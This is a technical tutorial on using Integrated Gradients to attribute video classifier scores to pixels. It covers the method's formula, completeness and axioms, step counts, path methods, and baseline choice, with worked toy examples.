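# Integrated Gradients for Explaining Video Classifiers

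## What it means to explain a video classifier's decision

A video classifier is a neural network that takes a clip and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "playing tennis", "free throw" or, in a detector of synthetic footage, "AI-generated". The network computes these scores using millions of learned weights, and the scores do not show which part of the footage produced them. Attribution methods try to identify those parts by dividing one output score among the elements of the input. Integrated Gradients is an attribution method that, on video, gives a signed number to every pixel of every frame. Software then turns those numbers into highlights over the footage.

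Engineers use such maps to analyse failures and find flaws in training data. In *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM*, Tian and Cohen (2026) wanted to know whether a basketball shot classifier relies on the shot itself or on something that accompanies it, such as a change on the scoreboard. A network that relies on the scoreboard could do well on familiar broadcasts but fail in an arena with different graphics.

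### A clip as a block of numbers

A digital video clip is an array with four dimensions: frame, height, width and colour channel. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014) trained networks on clips of 16 frames, each 112 pixels high and 112 wide, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel. Each clip therefore contains 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 numbers, compared with 37,632 for a single frame. Tian and Cohen still used this format in 2026.

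In *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) split each clip into 16 segments and kept one frame from each. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, so the network would never receive 284 of them, and no method could attribute anything to those frames. If a basketball leaves the shooter's hand between two sampled frames, an attribution map can at best mark the frames on either side.

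### Four kinds of classifier

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights (kernels) across its input and outputs, at each position, how well the local patch matches the kernel. A flat kernel applied to a stack of frames outputs a flat image, so the time dimension disappears after the first layer. Tran and colleagues used 3 × 3 × 3 kernels, which cover three neighbouring frames and output a volume that keeps the time dimension. They compared networks whose kernels spanned different numbers of frames on a dataset of 101 types of human action, and the network with single-frame kernels did worst. R(2+1)D, the network in Tian and Cohen's study, splits each 3D kernel into a spatial step and a temporal step.

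Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, instead ran an image network on each frame separately and passed the resulting vectors, in order, to a recurrent layer. Such a layer updates a hidden state from the current frame and the previous state, $h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$. Theirs was an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose learned gates control how much of the old state is kept at each step. The network outputs class probabilities at every frame, and the predicted label is the one with the highest average probability. Gradients tend to shrink as they pass back through many steps. Li and colleagues, who tested a network of this type, kept the opening frames from losing their gradient by blocking all gradient flow through the LSTM's states. If the block stays on while a map is computed, each frame's gradient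 reflects only the prediction at that frame's own step and omits the frame's influence on later predictions.

Video transformers start by cutting the clip into tubelets, small blocks of pixels that span several frames. Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues (2021), in *ViViT*, converted each tubelet into one vector, or token. A self-attention layer then computes a weight for every pair of tokens and uses these weights to mix the tokens' contents. In the simplest version, the pairs span the whole clip from the first layer, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. Current encoders still use tubelets. *Asleep at the Wheel* (2026), a study of driving footage, uses an encoder with two-frame tubelets and 16-by-16 patches; blocks of that shape would cut the 16-frame clip above into 8 × 7 × 7 = 392 tokens of 1,536 numbers each. That encoder comes from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), where the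 researchers froze it and trained only a small attention-based classifier on top. Gradients can still pass through the frozen weights to the pixels.

The most recent of the four designs does without attention. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *VideoMamba*, string the patches of all frames into one sequence and carry a hidden state along it:

$$h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C h_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the patch at position $t$, $y_t$ is the output, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are matrices that the network partly recomputes from the input as it goes. This is a state-space model. VideoMamba scans the sequence forwards and backwards, and its cost grows only in proportion to the sequence's length: for 64-frame clips it needed a fortieth of the GPU memory of TimeSformer, a video transformer.

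### Target score, gradient and attribution map

An explanation starts with the choice of one output number, the target score. Usually this is a class's logit (the raw value $z_c$ from the last layer) or its probability, which the softmax function computes from all the logits together:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

A map of a class's probability can differ from a map of its logit. For example, a patch of net might raise the probability of "tennis" only by lowering the logit for "badminton", and a map of the tennis logit would leave that patch blank.

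The gradient of the target score $S$ is the array of its partial derivatives $\partial S/\partial x_{t,i,j,k}$, one for each colour value $k$ of each pixel $(i,j)$ in each frame $t$. If the derivative for some red value is 0.3, then raising that value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003, with all other values fixed. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all 602,112 derivatives in one backward pass.

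An attribution map is an array with one number per input element, which measures how much that element contributed to the target score. Many methods merge the three colour values of each pixel, which leaves 200,704 numbers for the clip above. The raw gradient can serve as a crude map, but it measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each element, not how much the element contributed. Integrated Gradients comes closer to measuring contribution by summing gradients along a path from a reference clip, such as a black one, to the actual clip.

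These explanations show only which elements of an input a score depended on. They don't show whether the label is correct, since the procedure can produce an attribution map for any label. Tian and Cohen's network classified 69.3% of 1,121 test clips correctly, and the same procedure yields a map for each of the roughly 340 errors.

A map also doesn't show what the network recognised. If it highlights a tennis racket, the network may be responding to the racket's shape or to the swing. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Explainability in Video Action Recognition*, tested for specific concepts directly. They gathered 25 to 30 example clips of a concept, found the direction in the network's inner layers that separates those clips from random ones, and measured how strongly the network responded along that direction when shown tennis videos. In the later layers, moving rackets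 and players mattered far more than still pictures of the same things repeated as video. They tested only one action class on one network, so the result is more an illustration than a general finding.

### Three families of method

Li and colleagues sort attribution methods by how they obtain their numbers.

| Family | How it scores the input | What it needs | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (plain gradient, Integrated Gradients) | Carries the gradient of the target score back to the pixels | The network's weights and a backward pass | Every pixel of every frame, often with a noisy look |
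| Activation-based (Grad-CAM) | Weights the outputs of an inner layer by their gradients | Access to a suitable inner layer, usually the last convolutional one | The grid of that layer, stretched to the size of the clip |
| Perturbation-based (occlusion, LIME, RISE) | Hides regions and records how the score changes | Inputs and outputs only, but often thousands of runs | The regions that the user chose to hide |

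Grad-CAM takes the channels $A_k$ of an inner layer, averages the gradient of the score over each channel to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the R(2+1)D layer that Li and colleagues used, each channel has 7 × 7 spatial positions and one-eighth as many time steps as the clip has frames. The resulting map has 2 × 7 × 7 = 98 values, which software interpolates over 200,704 pixel positions. Much of the smoothness of a Grad-CAM overlay comes from this interpolation. Li and colleagues describe this family of methods as tied to convolutional networks, though Saha and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a video transformer.

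Perturbation methods need no access to the network's interior, but they take a lot of computation. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) adapted six of them to video. Working pixel by pixel is often infeasible, so the methods first group pixels into regions, either blocks or patches of similar colour, and give every pixel in a region the same score. LIME and RISE then repeatedly hide about half the regions at random and estimate each region's effect from the changes in the output. The standard LIME software for images defaults to 1,000 runs per explanation, and RISE's original experiments used 4,000 or 8,000. Video generally needs more, unless the regions are made larger. There is also no neutral way to hide a region, because a black or grey patch may itself be unlike anything in the training data.

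Gradient-based methods, by contrast, give full resolution with few runs. Some, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, replace the ordinary backward pass with rules written specially for each type of layer. Integrated Gradients uses ordinary gradients, so it works on all four kinds of classifier.

Attention weights and predictions of where people look in a scene can produce pictures similar to attribution maps, so they are easily confused with them. Attention weights set how much of each token a layer of the network mixes into the others. A large weight on a token does not establish that the token moved the final score, because later layers may cancel its contribution, and beyond the first layer each token already holds a mixture of others. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cite several studies that cast doubt on attention as an explanation,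 and they call for testing it in the same way as any other method. Researchers call both gaze predictions and attribution maps "saliency maps", but gaze predictions describe human viewers rather than a classifier's decision.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Li and colleagues searched for the smallest part of a clip that keeps the target score high when the rest is blurred. On a set of 24 sports and everyday actions, 5% of the clip could be enough. For basketball, that 5% could be on the backboard and leave out the players. The evidence is fairly direct, since the network still gave a high probability to what remained. However, such searches can also find artificial patterns that raise the score, and the team had to add smoothness constraints to counter this.

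If one method highlighted the backboard and another the player with the ball, most viewers would prefer the map of the player, even though this classifier relies on the backboard. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it convinces people. The player map is more plausible, but only the backboard map is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind when it informs an important decision, such as when a judge reads one alongside a prediction of reoffending.

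Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether a map matched the model's workings would not need the map. Labels that humans draw on the footage are also unsuitable, because they mark what the model *should* have used. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses something. They want faithfulness judged by degree, on particular models and inputs.

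One can alter the footage and measure how the classifier's score changes. Tian and Cohen reviewed twenty Grad-CAM maps by eye and found most of the weight around the shooter and the net, with some on the courtside crowd in three of five three-point shots. They then blurred the central 60-by-60-pixel region of every test clip. Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 43.7%, compared with 50.9% when they blurred a randomly placed region of the same size. The 7.2-point gap probably understates how much the centre matters, because a 60-pixel square inside a 112-pixel frame always covers at least about a third of the central region. But the centre contains the player, ball, net and background together, so the test cannot separate their effects or rule out the crowd as a shortcut.

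### Why video is harder than still images

The evidence for a clip's label may lie in the difference between two frames, whereas in a photograph it has to be somewhere in the picture. Saha and colleagues give the example of picking an object up and placing it down, where the frames of one action played in reverse show the other. Li and colleagues, in their work on VideoMamba, mention opening and closing. No single pixel or frame distinguishes the actions in such a pair. This is less of a problem for labels that name things. *JFAA* (2026), a technical report on predicting kitchen actions, separates the verb and noun in an action label on the grounds that verbs depend mainly on motion and nouns more on appearance and scene.

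An attribution map assigns one number to each pixel and cannot represent relations between pixels. Hiley, Preece and Hicks (2019) note in *Explainable Deep Learning for Video Recognition Tasks* that this makes it hard to tell whether a highlighted region of a frame mattered for its appearance or its movement.

Classifiers that detect different things can have identical attribution maps. In a toy example, a clip has two frames with a left and a right spot, whose brightness is $L_1, R_1$ in the first frame and $L_2, R_2$ in the second. One classifier detects rightward motion with the score $L_1R_2 - R_1L_2$. The other detects only the presence of a bright object, with the score $L_1 + R_1 + L_2 + R_2$. When an object of brightness 1 moves from left to right, $L_1 = R_2 = 1$ and the other two values are 0. A simple attribution method, which multiplies each input value by its gradient, assigns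 1 to $L_1$ and $R_2$ and 0 to the other two values for both classifiers. Reversing the clip changes the motion score from 1 to −1 but leaves the presence score at 2.

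## How Integrated Gradients scores each pixel

Multiplying each input value by its gradient, as in the toy example above, breaks down once a score stops rising. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a function of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The function rises in a straight line from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1 for every larger $x$, a flattening called saturation. At $x = 2$, the gradient is 0, so the simple method attributes nothing to $x$, even though $x$ is the only input and raising it from 0 to 2 increased the score from 0 to 1.

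Video classifiers can saturate too. Once a clip contains plenty of evidence for "tennis", brightening one more racket pixel may not change the score. The softmax also shrinks the gradient of a class's probability as the classifier becomes more confident. The derivative of the probability $p_c$ with respect to the class's logit is $p_c(1-p_c)$, which falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to 0.0099 at 0.99.

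Integrated Gradients (IG) avoids this problem by computing the gradient at many points between a baseline and the input, including points where the score is still rising.

### The formula

For a target score $F$, a clip $x$ and a baseline clip $x'$, IG attributes to the $i$-th number of the clip

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

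The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ is a clip part of the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. If the baseline is black, $\alpha = 0.25$ gives the whole clip at a quarter of its brightness, and increasing $\alpha$ to 1 brightens all frames together. The path therefore runs through versions of the whole clip, not through its frames in order.

The integral is the average gradient with respect to one colour value over this fade-in. The factor $x_i - x'_i$ is how much that value changes. Multiplying the two gives a change in score, so an attribution has the same units as the target score.

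For the saturating function, the path from 0 to 2 is $2\alpha$. The slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral of the slope over $\alpha$ is 1/2. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the function's total increase along the path.

A negative attribution means that moving a value from its baseline to its actual level lowered the score, on average along the path. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, the lesions had positive attributions at their rims and negative ones inside. They interpreted this as a sign that the network relies on the boundary. A value that equals its baseline gets an attribution of 0, however the network uses it. With a black baseline, this includes every black pixel in the clip, which is one reason the choice of baseline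 matters.

### Why the attributions add up to the score

Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the score along the fade-in. By the chain rule, its slope is the sum of what all the input values contribute at that moment:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the attributions. Integrating the left-hand side gives $g(1) - g(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Hence

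$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the baseline. If the tennis logit is 8.2 for a 16-frame clip and 0.7 for a black baseline clip, the 602,112 attributions add up to 7.5. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero, because the attributions then add up to roughly the clip's own score.

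Completeness also makes partial sums meaningful, so one can add up the attributions in a frame, or inside a box around a player, and report the result as a share of the total. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. In one molecule, pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

The proof needs care because networks with ReLU and max-pooling layers have points where the gradient doesn't exist. Sundararajan and colleagues required only that $F$ be continuous and have a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is too weak. Their counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 even though its slope is 0 almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0.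 They prove completeness under two stronger conditions. The score must never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input (Lipschitz continuity), and it must have a gradient at almost every point of the path.

Common networks meet the first condition but may not meet the second. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a kink wherever its two inputs are equal, so the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays on the kink. Software still returns an answer, but that answer can depend on the order of the inputs in the code. If the code computes the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ and takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, all the credit goes to $x_2$, and swapping the inputs gives it all to $x_1$ instead. A freeze-frame could cause such a tie in a network that takes a maximum over time, because every frame would produce the same value.

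### The algorithm

A computer can evaluate the gradient at only finitely many points, so it replaces the integral with a Riemann sum over $m$ equal steps:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For a video clip, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the target score, for example the logit of the predicted class, and a baseline clip of the same size as the input.
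2. Choose the number of steps $m$ and build the $m$ intermediate clips $x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')$. The last one is the input itself.
3. Run each intermediate clip forward through the network to get its score, then backpropagate from that score to the pixels to get an array of gradients.
4. Average the $m$ gradient arrays.
5. Multiply the average, element by element, by $x - x'$.
6. Add up all the attributions and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If the gap is too large, increase $m$ and start again from step 2.

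With five steps on the saturating function, the evaluation points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is $2 \times 2/5 = 0.8$. With 50 steps, one point is exactly at the kink. If the software treats the slope there as 0, then 24 of the 50 slopes are 1 and the estimate is 0.96. The correct answer is 1, so the gaps of 0.2 and 0.04 are numerical error.

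Step 6 works because the gap from completeness measures this error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the total error for any score with a continuous gradient. However, errors in individual attributions can cancel in that total. For the score $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the exact attributions are 1 and −1, but five steps give 1.2 and −1.2. Both are off by 20%, yet their total is 0, as completeness requires. A small gap is therefore necessary for an accurate map but doesn't guarantee one. Checking that the map stops changing as $m$ grows would catch this error.

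### How many steps a clip needs

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value. For a translation network, they used 100 to 1,000 steps because its output responded to the input in a highly nonlinear way.

Recent papers use very different numbers of steps. In a comparison of attribution methods for image classifiers, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses 200 steps for IG and most of its variants. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, needed 512 points for each of 123 reference inputs and 2,048 for each of the other five. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a completeness error below 1% of the output difference with as few as 8 steps, on 1,012 images with a black baseline. Its method divides the score among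 routes through the network instead of among pixels, but it relies on the same kind of sum. The ranking of the most important routes took about 64 steps to stabilize for the vast majority of images. These step counts may not suit a video classifier, so the completeness check has to be run for each model and preferably for each clip.

Theory gives a rough guide to how the error shrinks. If the gradient changes along the path at a bounded rate $L$, the error in the total is at most

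$$\frac{L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2m},$$

a standard bound that *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) applies to each segment of its own paths. Doubling the number of steps halves the bound. At a ReLU kink, though, the gradient jumps and the bound no longer applies. On the saturating function, 49 steps give 0.98, which is closer than the 0.96 from 50 steps, simply because no point lands on the kink.

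Choosing the evaluation points differently can also improve accuracy without computing more gradients. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an error estimate in which each step contributes in proportion to the square of its length and to how fast the integrand is changing there. Placing the points closer together where the gradient changes quickly therefore reduces the error. One can also evaluate the gradient in the middle of each step instead of at its end. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that for smooth scores this midpoint rule is accurate to second order, meaning that doubling the steps cuts the error to about a quarter. On the saturating function, the midpoint rule with 50 steps gives exactly 1.

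The choice of target score also affects the error. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* uses logits to avoid softmax saturation. Suppose a two-class network's logit difference rises steadily from −10 to 10 during the fade-in. The probability then climbs from almost 0 to almost 1, with three-quarters of the climb in the middle fifth of the path. Five steps recover the change in the logit difference exactly, but they estimate the change in probability as 0.86 instead of 1.00.

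Each step requires one forward and one backward pass through the whole network, so a map with 300 steps takes 300 of each, while a plain gradient map takes one of each. The completeness check adds one forward pass for the baseline, since the last step already computes the input's score.

These counts are per clip. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 18 complete 16-frame clips, so explaining all of them with 50 steps each would take 900 forward and 900 backward passes. The intermediate clips don't depend on one another, so the network can process them in batches if memory allows. Fifty of them hold about 30 million input numbers, and backpropagation also needs the inner layers' outputs for each one.

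### Two toy clips

A clip with one pixel per frame is small enough to work through by hand. Let it have two frames of brightness $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the classifier detect brightening:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

For the input (0.2, 0.9) the score is 0.7. On the path from a black baseline, the second frame is brighter than the first at every point after the start, so the gradient is −1 for $x_1$ and +1 for $x_2$ all the way. The attributions are

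$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 0.2 \times (-1) = -0.2, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9,$$

and they add up to 0.7.

The signs are correct relative to black. The first frame's brightness of 0.2 lowered the score, because a black first frame would have made the contrast larger. But the classifier responds to the change between the frames, and a viewer who sees a strong positive mark on the second frame and a weak negative one on the first might conclude that it looks for a bright final frame. If the first frame were black, its attribution would be 0, even though its darkness is half of what the classifier detects.

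The same classifier's attributions can change abruptly when the clip barely changes. For the clip (0.50, 0.51), which brightens very slightly, the attributions are −0.50 and 0.51. Swapping the frames changes the score by only 0.01, but both attributions become 0 because the ReLU stays off along the entire path. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove that IG can be unstable in this way for networks with ReLU or max layers, but is stable when the gradient varies smoothly.

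Now let the classifier require both frames to be bright:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2.$$

At (1, 1) the score is 1. The gradient with respect to each frame is the brightness of the other frame, which equals $\alpha$ on the way up from black. Each frame therefore gets

$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \frac{1}{2}.$$

The score is 0 if either frame is black, so neither frame produces half of it alone. IG also assigns 1/2 to each frame when the classifier averages them, $F = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, and in that case a single bright frame does produce a score of 1/2. IG divides the first classifier's joint effect into two separate shares, and the map doesn't show that the effect was joint. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address interactions between inputs.

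The motion detector in the previous section, $L_1R_2 - R_1L_2$, contains the same kind of product. When the object moves from left to right, IG gives 1/2 each to $L_1$ and $R_2$, which add up to the detector's score of 1. Gradient times input gave 1 to each, counting the score twice. For the presence detector, IG still gives 1 and 1, so the two detectors' maps now differ in strength but mark the same spots.

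When a score multiplies more inputs together, IG generally gives each one a smaller share of the credit. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that, for a product of powers of the inputs and a zero baseline, each input's share is proportional to its exponent. If a score multiplies one value from each of 16 frames, each frame gets 1/16 of the credit, even though blacking out any one of them would reduce the score to 0.

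### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG mainly by listing axioms, the properties an attribution method should have, and checking which methods satisfy them. They also considered experiments, such as altering the top-ranked pixels and measuring the drop in score. But a surprising result could come from the unnatural altered images, a badly behaved network or a bad attribution method, and they found no way to distinguish these causes experimentally.

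Besides completeness, they used five axioms. The second column states each one for an input clip and a baseline clip.

| Axiom | Requirement | Why IG satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the clips differ in one value and have different scores, that value gets a non-zero attribution | Unchanged values get 0, so by completeness the changed one gets the entire difference |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | IG uses only the gradient of the overall function |
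| Dummy | A value that the score never depends on gets 0 | Its gradient is 0 along the whole path |
| Linearity | The attributions for $aF + bG$ are $a$ times those for $F$ plus $b$ times those for $G$ | Gradients and integrals are both linear |
| Symmetry | Two inputs that can be swapped without changing the score get equal attributions if they have equal values in the clip and in the baseline | The two values stay equal along the straight line, and so do their gradients |

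Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the saturating function shows. So does guided backpropagation, a variant that passes a signal back through a ReLU only if that ReLU is on for the actual input. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT avoid this problem by using finite differences in place of gradients. DeepLIFT, for example, compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. But finite differences don't satisfy the chain rule in general, so the result can depend on how the network is wired. Sundararajan and colleagues give two small networks that compute the same function. Both methods produce different maps for the two networks, while IG produces the same map.

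Because IG is linear, if a video classifier averages the scores of an appearance network and a motion network, its IG map is the average of the two networks' maps, provided that both networks take the same pixels as input and both maps use the same baseline.

### Path methods and cost sharing

IG follows a straight line, but any route $\gamma$ from the baseline to the input gives an attribution method of the same kind:

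$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

These are the path methods. They all satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy and linearity, by essentially the same proofs as for IG, but they can divide the credit differently. Lerma and Lucas illustrate this with the product $x_1x_2$, where the first frame's attribution is the area under the path in the unit square and the second frame's is the area above it, so the two always add up to 1. A path that first brightens frame 1 fully and then frame 2 gives all the credit to frame 2, while the straight line gives each frame half.

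The mathematics of IG comes from cost-sharing problems in economics, where $F$ is the cost of a project, the inputs are the participants' demands, and the attributions are their bills. IG corresponds to a rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Under this rule, everyone's demand rises from zero in proportion, and each participant pays the marginal cost of their demand at every moment. For example, suppose a project's cost is the cube of total demand, and two participants demand 1 and 3 units. The total cost is 64. The marginal cost averages 16 per unit as demand rises, so the bills are 16 and 48.

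The Shapley–Shubik method, also from the cost-sharing literature, switches each input from its baseline to its final value in a single jump and averages the results over every possible order of switching. In the same example, it assigns 19 and 45.

Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG and Shapley–Shubik on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). IG raises both inputs in proportion, so $x_1$ is always smaller and alone determines the score, which gives attributions of (1, 0). Shapley–Shubik changes one input at a time. The input that changes second gets credit for the whole increase, because the minimum stays at 0 until both have changed, and averaging the two orders gives (1/2, 1/2). IG therefore credits only the input that limits the score, while Shapley–Shubik credits both because both are necessary. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the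 methods somewhat subjective. The example supports this, because lowering $x_2$ from 3 to 2 doesn't change the score, but lowering it to 0 reduces the score to 0.

Their practical objection to Shapley–Shubik is that it takes too much computation. With $n$ inputs there are $n!$ orders, and each order takes $n$ runs of the network. For the 16-frame clip, one order takes 602,112 runs, while IG takes at most a few hundred in total. Switching inputs one at a time also produces mixtures of input and baseline that may look like nothing in the training data, although the same may be true of the dimmed clips IG uses, such as one at 5% brightness.

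### Is Integrated Gradients the only method that fits?

Later work has refuted, as stated, two uniqueness claims by Sundararajan and colleagues. The first was that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second was that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. If both were true, anyone who accepted the axioms would have to accept IG.

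The first rests on a theorem by Eric Friedman about cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that in cost sharing, costs never fall when demand rises, and nobody is charged a negative amount. Neither condition holds for a neural network, where a brighter pixel can lower the score. Allowing negative attributions also allows paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem excludes.

A path of this sort can produce absurd results on the product $x_1x_2$. Suppose it brightens frame 1 and then frame 2, darkens them in the same order, and then brightens them again in that order. Changes to frame 1 affect the score only while frame 2 is bright, and the only such change is the darkening. Frame 1 therefore gets −1, even though brightening it can never lower the score, and frame 2 gets 2. The total is 1, as completeness requires, and the path also satisfies the other three axioms.

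Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity: if no move from the baseline towards the input lowers the score, no attribution may be negative. For smooth scores, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages of path methods whose paths never reverse the direction of change in any pixel value. The result extends to ReLU networks as long as the paths don't run along kinks. IG and Shapley–Shubik both belong to this class, so the repaired theorem narrows the choice of methods but doesn't single one out.

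Lerma and Lucas found the flaw in the second claim. Symmetry constrains a path only when two inputs have equal values in the clip and equal values in the baseline. In all other cases, the path is free to curve. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example:

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,t^{(x_i - x'_i)^2}.$$

For the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) with a black baseline, this path is straight and gives 1/2 to each frame, as IG does. At (1, 0.5) the path bends and gives attributions of 0.4 and 0.1, whereas IG gives 0.25 to each frame. Both methods preserve symmetry. Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines because of it.

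Affine scale invariance rules out such curves because it requires that a change of units not affect the attributions. For example, it shouldn't matter whether software stores brightness from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. The curved path above violates this axiom because its shape depends on the size of $x_i - x'_i$. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, among path methods whose paths never double back, only IG satisfies both this axiom and symmetry. They also characterise IG in three other ways, without assuming a path at the outset.

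| Starting class | Axioms that leave only IG |
|---|---|
| Path methods that never double back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods that use a baseline, for scores with a convergent power series | Division of products in proportion to the exponents, continuity under approximation by polynomials |

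Proportionality requires that if the score depends only on the sum of the inputs, and the baseline is zero, each attribution is proportional to the input's size. The bills of 16 and 48 in the cost example satisfy this axiom, unlike the Shapley–Shubik bills of 19 and 45. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one score never rises faster with input $i$ than another score does with input $j$, input $i$ doesn't receive more credit per unit of change than input $j$. For networks with kinks, symmetric monotonicity must either be worded more generally or be combined with non-decreasing positivity.

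These theorems support IG better than the original proofs did, but they are only as persuasive as their axioms. The rule that divides credit for a product among its variables according to their exponents comes close to assuming the answer. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks. They also doubt that a single best method exists, because no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

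The theorems also take the baseline as given. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) compute attributions for the product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) using two baselines. The attributions are (1/2, 1/2) with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0), and both results satisfy all the axioms.

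## Choosing the baseline and the path for a clip

An IG attribution is a share of the difference between the model's scores for the input clip and a baseline clip, so it depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey reduce the choice of baseline to the question "Compared to what?"

The attributions for the brightening detector from the previous section, $F = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, depend on the baseline. With a black baseline, the attributions for the clip (0.2, 0.9) were −0.2 and 0.9. If the baseline instead repeats the clip's first frame, giving (0.2, 0.2), only the second frame changes along the path. The slope with respect to that frame is 1, so the attributions become 0 and 0.7. Other motionless baselines give different attributions again.

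| Baseline clip | First frame | Second frame |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| First frame frozen (0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.7 |
| Average of the two frames (0.55, 0.55) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Second frame frozen (0.9, 0.9) | 0.7 | 0 |
| White (1, 1) | 0.8 | −0.1 |

The detector scores 0 on all five baselines, and every row adds up to 0.7. The table is a two-pixel illustration, not a measurement on a real classifier.

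### What each baseline treats as absent

A black baseline treats black as the absence of a feature. IG gives zero attribution to any value that equals its baseline, so a hockey puck or a referee's black shirt does not show up in the map. A baseline of any other single colour hides the parts of an object that have that colour. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows the problem with a black baseline in IG maps of an image classifier, where the black parts of a killer whale are unmarked. The paper also describes a model that predicts a patient's risk from blood sugar. With a baseline of 0, IG gives zero attribution to a blood sugar of 0, although that level would be fatal.

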